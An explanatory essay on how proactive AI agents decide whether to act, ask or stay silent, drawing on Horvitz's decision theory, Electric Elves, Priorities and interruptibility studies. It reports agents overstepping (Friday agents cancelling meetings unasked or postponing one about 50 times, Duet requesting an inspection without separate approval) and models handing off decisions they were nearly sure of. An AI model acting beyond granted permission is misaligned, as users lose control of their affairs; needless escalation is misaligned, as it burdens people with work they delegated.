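# How AI agents that act without being asked can infer what matters to their user

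## What must an agent decide when nobody has asked it for anything?

A proactive agent is an AI system that starts work or contacts its user without being asked. Most AI assistants instead respond to a question or an order. A proactive agent reads its user's email, calendar and task lists in the background, picks out the few things that seem to deserve action, and either deals with them or brings them to the user. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each launched one in the autumn of 2026. To do the job well, the agent has to estimate what matters to its user, who has usually never written it down.

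Suppose three messages arrive at an agency with 40 employees one morning in mid-October. One is an invitation to a client meeting at two that afternoon. Another is a software supplier's notice that the agency's annual plan will renew on November 1 instead of December 1, at a new rate. The last is the agency's own client newsletter, which also goes to all staff.

The supplier's notice comes from Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, an essay on the blog of a company that sells a competing product. In his example, the supplier writes to the office manager, while the operations lead plans to cut seats (paid user accounts) before December 1 and the finance lead has the renewal in December's budget. Suppose the operations lead wanted to drop ten seats at $600 a year each. If she learns the new renewal date too late, the agency pays $6,000 for accounts nobody wants. The finance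 lead would have to move the expense to a different month. The office manager loses nothing personally, but should forward the notice. The office manager's agent can only work this out if it knows about the operations lead's plan, which may not appear in any app the office manager has connected.

Each of the other two messages matters to a different set of staff. The account manager who runs the client's project has to answer the invitation this morning because it clashes with a dentist's appointment. The operations lead was only copied in as a courtesy and can ignore it. Almost everyone can ignore the newsletter, but it matters to the copywriter who wrote it, because clients who open it will find any dead links.

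The same message can reach people with different plans, budgets and jobs, and an agent has to learn about these from somewhere other than the message.

### How a proactive agent differs from a reminder

A calendar alarm also contacts its user unprompted, and so does a rule such as "tell me when this supplier writes", but in both cases the user chose the trigger. In OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, eligible users can create a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, a new message appears in a Slack channel, or there is activity on a proposed code change in GitHub. Because the user has already decided that such events deserve action, the software has to do the task well but doesn't have to work out whether it is worth doing.

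The operations lead would have learned about the new date if such a rule had been in place and the supplier's mail had reached her, but she would have had to foresee that the supplier might move the date. Reynar argues that few teams build automations for atypical messages and that they handle these by hand. This seems right, and it is the main reason to want a proactive agent, because a preset trigger covers only what somebody thought of beforehand.

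Even an agent that runs on a schedule has to decide what to tell its user. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports from OpenAI's help pages that the company's agents run scheduled checks between conversations. The schedule determines when an agent looks, but the agent decides whether anything it finds is worth a message. Similarly, the user knows when a daily briefing will come, but the agent chooses what goes in it.

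A proactive agent still has some instructions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes users giving the agent goals and defining what it can do on its own. A goal like "keep our software costs down" gives the agent a general mandate, but nobody has asked it to read the supplier's notice, spot the date and connect it with the plan to cut seats.

### What the agent can do with an item

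For each message, appointment or task, the agent has five options. Here they are for the supplier's notice, in the operations lead's inbox:

- Stay silent. The agent leaves the notice alone. If the notice mattered, this is a miss.
- Prepare. The agent does work that the user doesn't see yet, such as finding out which seats nobody has used since summer and drafting a reply to the supplier.
- Suggest. It shows her a finished proposal, for instance a list of ten seats to cancel before November 1, and waits for her approval.
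- Ask. It puts a question to her before going further, because it lacks a fact (does she still want to cut seats?) or because the choice is hers to make. When it hands her the decision itself, it defers to her.
- Execute. It cancels the seats and tells her afterwards, or doesn't tell her.

Preparing, suggesting and executing differ in intervention depth, which is how far the agent goes on its own. Asking has no fixed place on that scale, since an agent can ask before it prepares anything or just before it executes. Timing is a separate choice. For example, the agent can prepare a suggestion now and wait until the end of the day to make it.

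The options also use different resources. Preparation takes computing power and access to the user's data but none of her attention, and the agent can throw away a draft she doesn't need. Each suggestion or question takes a little of her attention. Execution may take none when it goes right but a great deal when it goes wrong, especially if the action is hard to undo.

An OpenAI demonstration illustrates most of the decisions on the list. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes an agent that notices its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries, with what each would cost. Once the user has chosen, the agent shows the full order and places it only if the user approves. This caution is sensible where money is involved, but it means interrupting a busy user twice about one meal.

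### What the agent has to guess

To choose among these options, the agent needs estimates of four quantities: need, stakes, cost of delay and interruptibility.

Need is whether the user wants any help with the item. If the operations lead rang the supplier yesterday and cancelled the seats herself, even a perfect list of unused seats is a false alarm. Need is easy to overlook because an item with a deadline and money at stake can still look urgent after she has dealt with it.

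Stakes are what this user gains or loses if the agent handles the item well, handles it wrongly or misses it. These are separate amounts. Missing the notice costs the operations lead $6,000, while handling it wrongly could cancel ten seats that people are using and lock ten colleagues out of their software on a working day. High stakes are therefore a reason to bring an item to the user, and often a reason not to act on it without her.

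Cost of delay is the loss that grows, sometimes unevenly, while an item waits. The supplier's notice can sit for two weeks with almost no loss, and then the whole $6,000 falls due on November 1. The invitation has much smaller stakes for the account manager, but the loss grows through the morning as the client waits for an answer and other possible times fill up. Someone who could handle only one of them before lunch should usually pick the invitation. An agent that ranked the inbox by stakes alone would wrongly put the notice first.

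Interruptibility is how little a disturbance disrupts the user at a given moment. It is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on the item. If the operations lead is presenting to a client at ten, the same message about seats disrupts her more then than at eleven. The agent can hold the supplier's notice until a good moment, but the invitation can't wait as long, so the agent may have to interrupt her at a bad one.

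Together these determine an item's priority, which is how much it deserves action now, for this user, compared with everything else. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz turned this comparison into a rule of expected utility in the 1990s. Such a rule needs accurate numbers, but the agent can't read any of the four directly from the message. The supplier's notice contains a date and a rate, but the plan to cut seats may exist only in the operations lead's head, or in a remark she made in a meeting in August.

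The user also notices false alarms more easily than misses. A false alarm appears on her screen and annoys her at once, but she won't discover a miss until the supplier's invoice comes, and if the loss is less obvious than an invoice, she may never learn of it. This makes it hard for her to judge her own agent, and it is also a reason for readers to be careful with enthusiastic reviews of these products.

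### The agents on the market

Meta's agent, Muse, came first, on September 8, 2026. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) groups it with assistants that combine information from email, calendars and other apps, remember the user's preferences and act across those services. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks, and that about a quarter of them, or roughly 2.5 million people, used it on any given day.

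On September 29, OpenAI announced its agents, dots, which *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents". OpenAI gives each dot a separate cloud computer with a browser, and a dot can work with over 4,000 apps. Its user can talk to it in ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Between conversations, it looks through the apps its user has connected for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. It does this with read-only tools, which can open and search things but can't change or send them. Reynar quotes a case from OpenAI's launch in which a tester's dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice and sent it once he had approved it.

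While nobody is directing it, a dot is limited to read-only tools. It can stay silent, prepare something or bring a finding to its user, but misjudging the stakes can't by itself lead it to send an email or cancel an account. The limit doesn't stop it from misjudging whether the user needs something or can be interrupted, so it can still send a pointless notification in the middle of a presentation.

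For anything beyond background research, whether a dot needs approval depends on the action and the user's settings. According to Keverenge, users can write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them, and sensitive jobs such as changing a password always stay with the user. OpenAI also puts a separate check between a dot and its actions. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature need the user's approval. These controls concern permission, the authority a user has actually given. A Custom Rule can stop a dot from cancelling seats without approval, but the dot can't learn from that rule that the supplier's notice matters more to the operations lead than to the finance lead.

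On December 2 OpenAI extended dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus, and to Plus and Pro users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Ortiz, who had been sceptical of such agents, set one up on her phone and, without any further input, began to get notifications about things it had spotted. She found them amazing. Her account is good evidence that a dot can find things worth mentioning with very little instruction but, like any user's account, it is little evidence of what the dot passed over.

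Anthropic's agent, Claude Duet, followed on October 21 as a research preview, with a waitlist for paying subscribers in the United States. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) credits the product's helpfulness to the agent's judgment about "what needs you, what can wait, and when to check with you first". Duet works with Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack, the accounting program QuickBooks and thousands of other services. It sends a short brief each morning and messages the user during the day when it has finished a task or something needs attention. Shao adds that Duet checks connected accounts every few hours, because continual checking would use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. If an invitation to a meeting an hour away arrives just after a check, Duet could therefore miss it until the meeting is over, however good its judgment.

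The sample brief on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, shows how the company intends the options to work. The user is an imaginary café owner who is opening a branch in Chicago. Duet has built a checklist of 41 items from her last two openings. It counts 33 as done or on track, is watching 7, and brings her the one that needs her that day, a health permit with a $640 fee. It has filled in the form and is waiting for her to approve the payment. The approval request expires in eight minutes, so Duet also assumes she is free to look at her phone. It has drafted refunds for 27 wrong delivery orders. It also mentions that the espresso machine will arrive late, but doesn't ask her to do anything because the new date is still before the opening.

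After the payment goes through, Duet reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on November 6 or 7. The sample shows no separate approval for that message. Perhaps the owner's approval of the permit covers it, and most people would be glad not to hear about it beforehand. Still, the request is a small action taken for the owner, and it fits Anthropic's product page, where Duet "waits for your ok when it matters", better than the announcement. There, Duet checks with the user "before it acts on your behalf", and an automatic classifier also approves actions as a safeguard against steps the user didn't ask for. An agent that follows the announcement can ask every time, but one that follows the product page must first estimate the stakes to decide whether to ask. If the owner is away on November 6 and 7, it has estimated them wrongly.

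## How can the choice between acting, asking and staying silent be calculated?

Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a way to calculate this choice. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to software that steps in unprompted. Its rule is that an agent should act only when acting is better for the user, on average, than doing nothing. The average includes the outcome if the agent has guessed the user's wishes correctly and the outcome if it hasn't, each weighted by its probability.

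### The threshold for acting

Take the client meeting at two in the afternoon, and suppose the agent is able to accept the invitation for the account manager. Horvitz's rule needs five numbers. One is the probability *p* that she has a particular goal, here attending the meeting, given the evidence the agent has. The other four are utilities, which measure how good each possible outcome is for her:

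- The agent accepts and she wants to go.
- The agent accepts and she doesn't want to go.
- The agent stays silent and she wants to go.
- The agent stays silent and she doesn't want to go.

Suppose accepting the meeting is worth 10 if the user wants to go and −40 if she doesn't, because she would then have to back out on a client at short notice. Staying silent is worth 0 in both cases. This zero is a baseline, so if missing the meeting would hurt her, the 10 already includes the benefit of avoiding that harm.

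The expected utility of accepting is then

10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 40

and the expected utility of staying silent is 0. The two are equal at *p* = 0.8, which Horvitz calls the threshold probability. Above 0.8 the agent should accept, and below it the agent should leave the invitation alone. For any four utilities,

threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

where harm is how much worse an unwanted action is for the user than silence, and benefit is how much better a wanted action is for her than silence. Here that is 40 ÷ (40 + 10). Only the ratio counts. An unwanted acceptance is four times as bad as a wanted one is good, and the threshold would still be 0.8 if the amounts were $4,000 and $1,000.

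The threshold also depends on the user's circumstances. In Horvitz's examples, an unwanted action does more harm to someone who is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. Someone in a hurry loses more when the software fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

### Adding a question

Asking is a third option with two utilities of its own. Suppose a question is worth 8 if the account manager wants to go, a little less than a direct acceptance because she has to stop and answer it. If she doesn't want to go, it is worth −1, because the agent has bothered her for nothing. The expected utility of asking is

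8*p* − (1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 1

This creates two new thresholds. Asking becomes better than silence at *p* = 0.11, where 9*p* − 1 rises above 0. Accepting becomes better than asking at *p* = 0.95, where 50*p* − 40 rises above 9*p* − 1. Between these thresholds, the agent should ask. The old threshold of 0.8 no longer matters, since at that point accepting and staying silent are both worth 0 while asking is worth 6.2. Horvitz explains that asking tends to be best at intermediate probabilities because a needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, while someone who wants the action is usually better off if the agent takes it without asking.

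Suppose the same invitation goes to a designer who would only sit in. If the agent wrongly accepts for him, he can drop out and nobody minds, so the mistake counts as −4 instead of −40. Everything else stays the same. Accepting is now worth 14*p* − 4, which is more than asking is worth when *p* is above 0.60.

| User | Cost of a wrong acceptance | Ask when *p* is | Accept when *p* is | Accepting at *p* = 0.85 | Asking at *p* = 0.85 |
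|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account manager | 40 | 0.11 to 0.95 | above 0.95 | 2.5 | 6.65 |
| Designer | 4 | 0.11 to 0.60 | above 0.60 | 7.9 | 6.65 |

If the agent is 85% sure that each of them wants to go, it should ask the account manager and accept for the designer, because the stakes differ. An agent that used the same confidence threshold for everybody would get one of them wrong. With a threshold of 80%, it would commit the account manager to a meeting without asking her, and with a threshold of 90%, it would ask the designer unnecessarily.

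Interruptibility affects the value of asking. Suppose both people are busy, which lowers that value by a further 2. The range of *p* in which the agent should ask the account manager shrinks to between 0.33 and 0.90. For the designer the range disappears, and the agent should switch directly from staying silent to accepting at *p* = 0.29. When the user is busy and a mistake is easy to undo, acting can be more considerate than asking, even if the agent is unsure.

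### LookOut, the rule at work in an email program

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a system that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule something. Horvitz trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. LookOut did nothing if the probability was below its lower threshold, asked her if it was between the two thresholds, and went ahead if it was above the upper one.

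When LookOut went ahead, it only drafted an appointment. It found a date and time in the message, opened the calendar and filled in the details, which the user could correct before saving. If it guessed wrong, she only had to close a window, whereas an agent that wrongly accepts a client's invitation has already sent the client an answer. The calculation is the same for both, but an agent that carries out actions needs much higher thresholds for going ahead.

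Much of LookOut's design was meant to make wrong guesses less harmful. When LookOut couldn't find an exact date, it showed the most relevant day, week or month instead of guessing. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a wait that depended on how likely she was to want help. It also waited before offering help, because Horvitz had found that people take longer to be ready for help with longer messages. These measures change the utilities without changing the prediction, and they are still a good way to improve an agent whose predictions are mediocre.

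LookOut also kept learning. If the user opened her calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut stored that message as a new example of one that called for scheduling. This could improve *p* but not the utilities, which had default values that users could replace with their own. Users could also set the two thresholds directly, which is easier and has the same effect. For example, when the choice is only between acting and staying silent, setting the threshold at 0.9 implies that an unwanted action is nine times as bad as a wanted one is good. Horvitz reports measurements of timing but no trial of whether the default utilities suited users.

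### When the agent can wait and try again

Horvitz's rule applies to a single decision at one moment, but a real agent can ask, get no answer, wait, and ask again, and each step affects the next.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California an agent named Friday. One of Friday's tasks was to decide whether its user would make it to a meeting on time and tell the other attendees' agents. The first version learned rules from its user's past answers, including rules about when to leave a decision to the user. It didn't weigh how much harm a mistake or a delay would do. If the user hadn't replied within five minutes, Friday made the decision itself.

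One Friday agent wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when its five-minute limit ran out. A third postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its learned rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with planned sequences. For instance, Friday might ask the user, move the meeting back by 15 minutes to buy time, ask again, and finally decide for itself. They valued a decision by its expected quality minus the harm caused by waiting for it, averaged over the times at which the user might reply, and subtracted a further penalty for moving the meeting. Because the agent adds up these penalties beforehand, it can choose one longer postponement over fifty small ones. The group used this version around the clock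 for months and report that it consistently made sensible decisions. They were judging their own system, though any bad decisions would have affected them too.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, give a more general version for agents built on language models. The agent never sees the user's true situation, so they call it a hidden state. It has five parts:

- the task and its surroundings
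- the user's goals and preferences
- what she needs and how urgently
- how busy and interruptible she is
- longer-term outcomes that she herself would endorse

The agent holds a belief about this state, which is a probability for each way things might be. After each step, it first adjusts the belief for what may have changed in the meantime, including changes it caused itself. It then gives more weight to the states that best explain what it has just observed.

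In an example of the second stage, the agent is 85% sure that the designer wants to attend, and it sees him open the invitation and close it without replying. Suppose he does this with 30% of the meetings he wants to attend and 60% of those he doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he wants to attend falls to 74%, and the agent should still accept. If he does the same thing again an hour later, and the two occasions are independent, the probability falls to 59%. That is just below his threshold of 60%, so the agent should now ask him.

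The agent then compares the best thing it could do now with staying silent. In the simple rule, silence was worth 0, as though the agent would never look at the invitation again. Tang and colleagues instead include in the value of silence whatever the agent might usefully do later. Suppose the account manager has asked her dentist to move the appointment and expects an answer within the hour. The dentist is 85% likely to agree, and she will want to go to the meeting only if that happens. An agent that waits for the answer can accept the invitation if the dentist agrees, for a value of 10, and otherwise stay silent, for 0, which averages 8.5. If keeping the client waiting for an hour reduces that value by 1, waiting is worth 7.5, which is more than the 6.65 from asking her now. If it reduces the value by more than 1.85, the agent should ask at once. This calculation depends on estimating how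 much value is lost through delay, which Horvitz and two colleagues tried to do in an email system called Priorities.

Horvitz's thresholds are a special case of this model, in which the agent decides once and only the probability of need varies. Tang and colleagues show that each option's value then plots as a straight line against that probability, so the best choice can change only where two lines cross. Outside that case, a fixed threshold on need may be wrong. For example, even if the account manager certainly wants help with the invitation, the agent should stay silent if its draft reply to the client is clumsy.

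Tang and colleagues offer the full model as a way to analyse agents and don't assume that existing agents solve it. To solve it for one person, an agent would have to know how her needs and mood change over the day and how she reacts to each kind of interruption, and nobody has those numbers. The model is more useful for spotting what a simpler agent has left out, such as the chance that an answer will turn up by itself.

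### Why permission stays out of the sum

Tang and colleagues let the agent estimate whether the user would be willing to let it act, which they treat as part of the hidden state, but not whether she has actually given permission. They record permission in a separate ledger, which lists what the agent may do, to which objects, for what purpose and until when. The ledger changes only when the system verifies that the user has given consent, changed its scope or withdrawn it.

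Suppose the account manager has approved this client's last 20 invitations and the agent is now 98% sure that she wants to attend. Accepting is worth 9 and asking is worth 7.8, so under Horvitz's rule the agent should accept. In the model of Tang and colleagues, it can't accept unless the ledger contains permission to accept invitations for her. Her 20 approvals are good evidence about her wishes, but each covered only one meeting. The agent may still ask her for a standing permission, which would probably be the most useful question it could ask.

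Tang and colleagues remove forbidden actions from the list of options before comparing any of them. They argue that if a lack of permission were only a large penalty, a large enough benefit could outweigh it, and an agent that overestimated the benefits would overstep exactly when its estimate was most wrong. They also remove actions that carry more than a small, fixed probability of severe harm, even if the user has permitted them.

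The ledger helps with Anthropic's sample brief, in which Claude Duet requested an inspection after the café owner had approved only the permit fee. A vague entry like "handle the health permit" might cover that request, while "pay this fee today" clearly doesn't. Deciding how broadly to word each entry still takes judgment, but the owner can read and correct the ledger before the agent acts.

### Where do the numbers come from?

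The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. If an agent claims to be 97% sure that the account manager wants to go but is right only 85% of the time, it will accept when it should have asked. The rule also compares only the options that somebody has thought of, so it can miss the best one, such as proposing four o'clock for a meeting that clashes with the dentist. The figure of 8 for asking is right only if the account manager reads the question properly and answers it correctly.

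The biggest gap is the utilities. Nothing in the calculation produces the −40.

Researchers usually choose such numbers themselves. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the same kind of rule to robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. Derner assigns a penalty of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should execute it only when it is more than 95% sure that the instruction is clear. Derner rightly writes that the values "state a preference rather than an estimate". He keeps them separate from the probabilities, so an operator with different priorities can change them without refitting anything.

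In Derner's tests with three small language models, this method lost an average of 0.28 points per household instruction. The alternatives, including a prompt that told the model the penalties and let it choose, lost between 0.57 and 0.83. The comparison somewhat favours his method, because he had fitted it on 432 labelled household instructions and the prompted models had none. In two unfamiliar robot settings, it was significantly better in only 9 of 18 comparisons.

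A robot's operator can fill in a table of values, but few people will do that for their own inbox, and an experimenter can't do it for them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, simply set a correct guess at an animal to 1 and a correct medical diagnosis to 10. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, don't set a value for a user's attention, because it differs between users and isn't known in advance. Instead, they report the break-even value, above which a user would prefer the agent that asks less. This is more honest than assuming a value, but an agent still has to pick one when it decides whether to ask a question.

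If nobody sets the accuracy an agent needs before it acts without asking, the language model behind it in effect applies its own threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan. They told each model how accurate such predictions were and let it either go ahead or hand the decision to a human. They then estimated each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it handed over the decision half the time. The threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. For two other models it was above 100%, so they tended to hand over the decision even when they were almost certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

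If a mistake is *R* times as bad as interrupting a human, the right threshold is 1 − 1/*R*. By this formula, GPT-5-mini behaved as though a mistake were about twice as bad as an interruption, and GPT-5-nano as though it were eleven times as bad. A company that swapped one for the other in a personal agent could unintentionally change how often the agent interrupts people. Newer models will have other thresholds, and the companies that use them will have to measure those too.

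Telling a model how bad each outcome is helps only partly. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a mistake was four times as bad as handing over, its share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Asking a model how it weighs outcomes doesn't work well either. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used four models' probabilities and choices on medical cases to infer how each must have weighed a missed illness against a false diagnosis. All four struggled to describe the weights that best explained their own choices.

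Horvitz returned to the problem as a co-author of *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models small enough to run on a user's own computer. In one case, a student had failed all his courses. The penalty was 100 for offering him support he didn't need and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so the models should have offered support if they put the probability of his dropping out above 0.09. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given.

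The team then replaced one or both of the costs in some cases with irrelevant sentences of the same length. A model should then decline to choose, because it needs both costs to calculate the threshold. Without extra training or reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to between 85% and nearly 100%. This matters for a proactive agent because ordinary emails almost never state what a mistake would cost. The arithmetic doesn't need a language model, since ordinary code can compare three expected utilities without error once it has the numbers.

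The numbers can also be rough. At *p* = 0.85, asking about the meeting is better than accepting whenever the harm from a wrong acceptance is more than about 12, so the choice is the same whether the account manager's true figure is 20, 40 or 100. The agent only has to know whether her figure is above or below 12, and asking her once how she feels about backing out on clients could settle that for many future invitations.

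## How can a system estimate the cost of waiting and the cost of interrupting?

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) describes Priorities, an email system from Microsoft Research that was an early attempt to put numbers on both costs. When a message arrives, Priorities decides only whether to alert the user before she opens her inbox on her own, which is a narrower choice than the one between acting, asking and staying silent.

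### The cost of waiting

Priorities treats the cost of waiting as a rate. Each class of message, such as time-critical or normal, has its own loss per minute of delay. A text classifier estimates the probability that a message belongs to each class, and the system averages the rates, weighted by those probabilities. Horvitz and colleagues call this average the message's expected criticality.

Suppose a client writes to the account manager, "Could you ring me about the brochure?" There is a 10% chance that he has found a mistake in a brochure that is already at the printer's, in which case each minute of delay costs 6 units. There is a 90% chance that he only wants to chat about the next brochure, and then each minute costs 0.1 units. The expected criticality is

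0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.69 units a minute

If the account manager will next look at her inbox in 30 minutes, leaving the message until then costs 30 × 0.69 = 20.7 units on average. An alert that she reads at once avoids that cost, so the system should alert her if interrupting her costs 10 units, but not if it costs 25.

Most of the 20.7 comes from the unlikely case. A system that considered only the message's most likely class would treat it as routine, estimate the cost of waiting at 3 units and stay silent.

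The result also depends on when the account manager would have looked anyway. Horvitz and colleagues call the time between a user's unprompted checks the inspection interval, and they estimate it from the user's habits and current activity. If the account manager will look in ten minutes, waiting costs only 6.9 units, and even the lower-cost interruption isn't worth it. A morning brief like Claude Duet's gives the user another regular time to look, so anything that can wait for the next brief doesn't need its own alert.

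One alert can also cover several messages. Suppose an alert about one message costs 25 units and an alert about two costs 28. Two messages like the client's are worth 41.4 together, so the system should announce both in one alert, although neither justifies an alert alone. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values can overstate the benefit when the messages are about the same thing.

The constant rate simplifies their more general definition, which compares the best action now with the best action later and allows the loss to grow unevenly. In the case of the supplier's notice, spreading the operations lead's $6,000 evenly over the two weeks before November 1 gives about $430 a day, which is far too high in mid-October and far too low on October 31. An agent that handles deadlines therefore needs to use the date itself.

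The rule also assumes that the user will notice and understand the message once she opens her inbox. The operations lead could open hers forty times before November 1 and skip the subject line about a plan renewal each time. The wait ends when she realises that the new date clashes with her plan to cut seats, which might not happen until the invoice arrives. An agent that expected the wait to end when she next opened her inbox would badly underestimate the cost of waiting.

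### Judging urgency from the message

Priorities estimates the probabilities from clues in each message, including the sender's position in the company relative to the user, whether the user has replied to that sender before, and whether the message went to her alone or to a mailing list. It also looks for wording such as "as soon as possible", references to future dates, and the stock phrases of junk mail. A learning algorithm called a support vector machine learns how to weigh these clues by training on messages that a person has already sorted by urgency.

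Horvitz and colleagues trained one version of their system on about 1,500 messages and tested it on 500 that a user had picked from a large inbox, half of them urgent. They report that it sorted messages effectively, though hand-picked examples may leave out borderline cases. In another test, one of the three researchers rated the urgency of 200 emails received over three days on a scale from 1 to 100. These ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the system's estimates of expected criticality.

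This is a strong result for 1999, but it comes from one person who had helped to build the system. The correlation also doesn't show whether the rates are the right size, which the alerting rule depends on. If every rate were ten times too high, the correlation would still be 0.9, but the estimated cost of waiting for the client's message would be 207 units instead of 20.7, and the system would interrupt the account manager in almost any situation. The scores were also judgments of urgency, and nobody measured the actual cost of a delay.

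A current language model could interpret the client's message better than a system that only matches phrases from a list. For instance, it could recognize that "as soon as possible" means little in a newsletter. It would still need to be told that a brochure is at the printer's before it could estimate the chance of an expensive mistake.

Microsoft began using Priorities internally in 1998, and its page about *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (2003) describes the system as an ancestor of Outlook's Focus Inbox. But Iqbal and Bailey (2010), in *Oasis*, pointed out that nobody had yet shown that the decisions of Priorities and similar systems reduced the cost of interruptions.

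### The cost of interrupting

To estimate the cost of interrupting, Horvitz and colleagues model the user's attention. The possible states include focused writing, browsing documents, listening to a presentation, casual conversation and private time. Each combination of a state and a type of alert has a cost. For example, a window that covers the user's work until she closes it has a higher cost than one that disappears by itself. The system estimates the probability of each state from her calendar, the time of day, nearby deadlines, the sounds in her office and her activity on the computer.

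It then averages the costs, just as it averages the rates of loss. Suppose interrupting the account manager costs 5 units during routine work and 25 during a presentation. If there is a 75% chance she is doing routine work and a 25% chance she is presenting, an alert costs 10 units on average, and the system should tell her about the client's message. If her calendar and the sound of steady talking make it almost certain she is presenting, the cost rises to nearly 25, and the system shouldn't interrupt her yet.

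It can still alert her before she next looks at her inbox. Suppose the presentation ends in 15 minutes, after which an alert will cost only 5 units. Waiting until then costs 15 × 0.69 = 10.35, for a total of 15.35. This is better than alerting her immediately, at 25, or leaving the message for the full half hour, at 20.7. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* examines policies like this, which hold an alert while the user is busy but only up to a time limit, so the alert still arrives if the presentation overruns.

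This comparison leaves out that people who turn alerts off altogether may keep checking their inbox in case they have missed something. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) ran a two-week field study of how people worked without email alerts. According to Iqbal and Bailey, users preferred the disruption of alerts to checking repeatedly.

### Can sensors tell when someone is busy?

Priorities used a hand-built model of attention. Later studies tested whether a system could learn to recognise busy moments from data.

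In *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2003), Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues recorded 602 hours of video and sound in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, a computer asked each administrator to rate their interruptibility from 1 (most interruptible) to 5 (least). Students then watched the five minutes of recording before each of 672 prompts and noted events that a sensor could plausibly detect, such as talking, typing, phone calls and visitors.

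The best model used these events to predict whether someone was at 5, with 78.1% accuracy. A system that always assumed the administrators were interruptible would have been right 68.0% of the time. Talking and phone calls were the strongest clues.

The model missed 97 of the 215 moments when people least wanted an interruption, which the accuracy figure doesn't show. A more cautious version missed 70, but it wrongly judged people to be busy 99 times instead of 50. Which version is better for a user depends on how much she minds a badly timed interruption compared with a needless delay.

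In *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004), Fogarty, Hudson and Lai used real sensors in the offices of ten people at a corporate research laboratory. They installed microphones, motion detectors and switches on doors and phones, logged computer activity, and prompted people to rate their interruptibility, collecting 975 ratings. One intern found the prompts so annoying that she asked the researchers to remove the sensors. A single model for all ten people was right 79.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for always assuming that people were interruptible. Human observers who had watched the earlier recordings were right 76.9% of the time.

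Separate models for the three groups of staff did better:

| Group | Accuracy if it always assumes people are interruptible | Accuracy of the group's model | Share of the least interruptible moments it recognised | Two of the strongest clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 managers | 70.3% | 87.7% | 81% | Phone in use, mouse activity |
| 5 researchers | 68.0% | 81.1% | 61% | Talking, mouse activity in a programming tool |
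| 3 interns in shared offices | 73.6% | 80.1% | 37% | Mouse activity in what was probably a programming tool, movement in the room |

Together, these models were correct about 82% of the time. They used specific clues. For example, the researchers were less interruptible when using the mouse in their programming tool, but more interruptible just after typing quickly.

A proactive agent will usually have less information to work with. When Fogarty and colleagues used only computer activity and a laptop's built-in microphone, accuracy was 86.8% for the managers but 76.8% for four of the researchers. An agent with access only to email and a calendar lacks even those signals. The calendar may show that the account manager has a presentation at ten, but the agent would have no record that the client has cancelled by phone and she is free.

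These models also leave out what the interruption is about. Fogarty and colleagues suggest telling a caller that someone appears to be busy and letting the caller decide whether to interrupt. Mutlu's university lecture on proactive software, *AI as Design Material*, gives a similar example from Slack, which warns a sender that it is 2:30 in the morning for the recipient and offers to schedule the message for later. Leaving the decision to the sender works because the sender usually knows how important the message is. When a proactive agent discovers something by itself, there is no sender to ask, so it has to estimate the importance as well as the timing.

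### Waiting for a natural pause

A system can also look for a better moment to interrupt within the next few seconds or minutes. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, Iqbal and Bailey (2005) gave 12 people route-planning, document-editing and email-sorting tasks on a computer. In earlier experiments, they had used pupil size to find where in each task mental effort was lowest and highest. They interrupted people at those moments, or at random ones, with a news article that needed a title.

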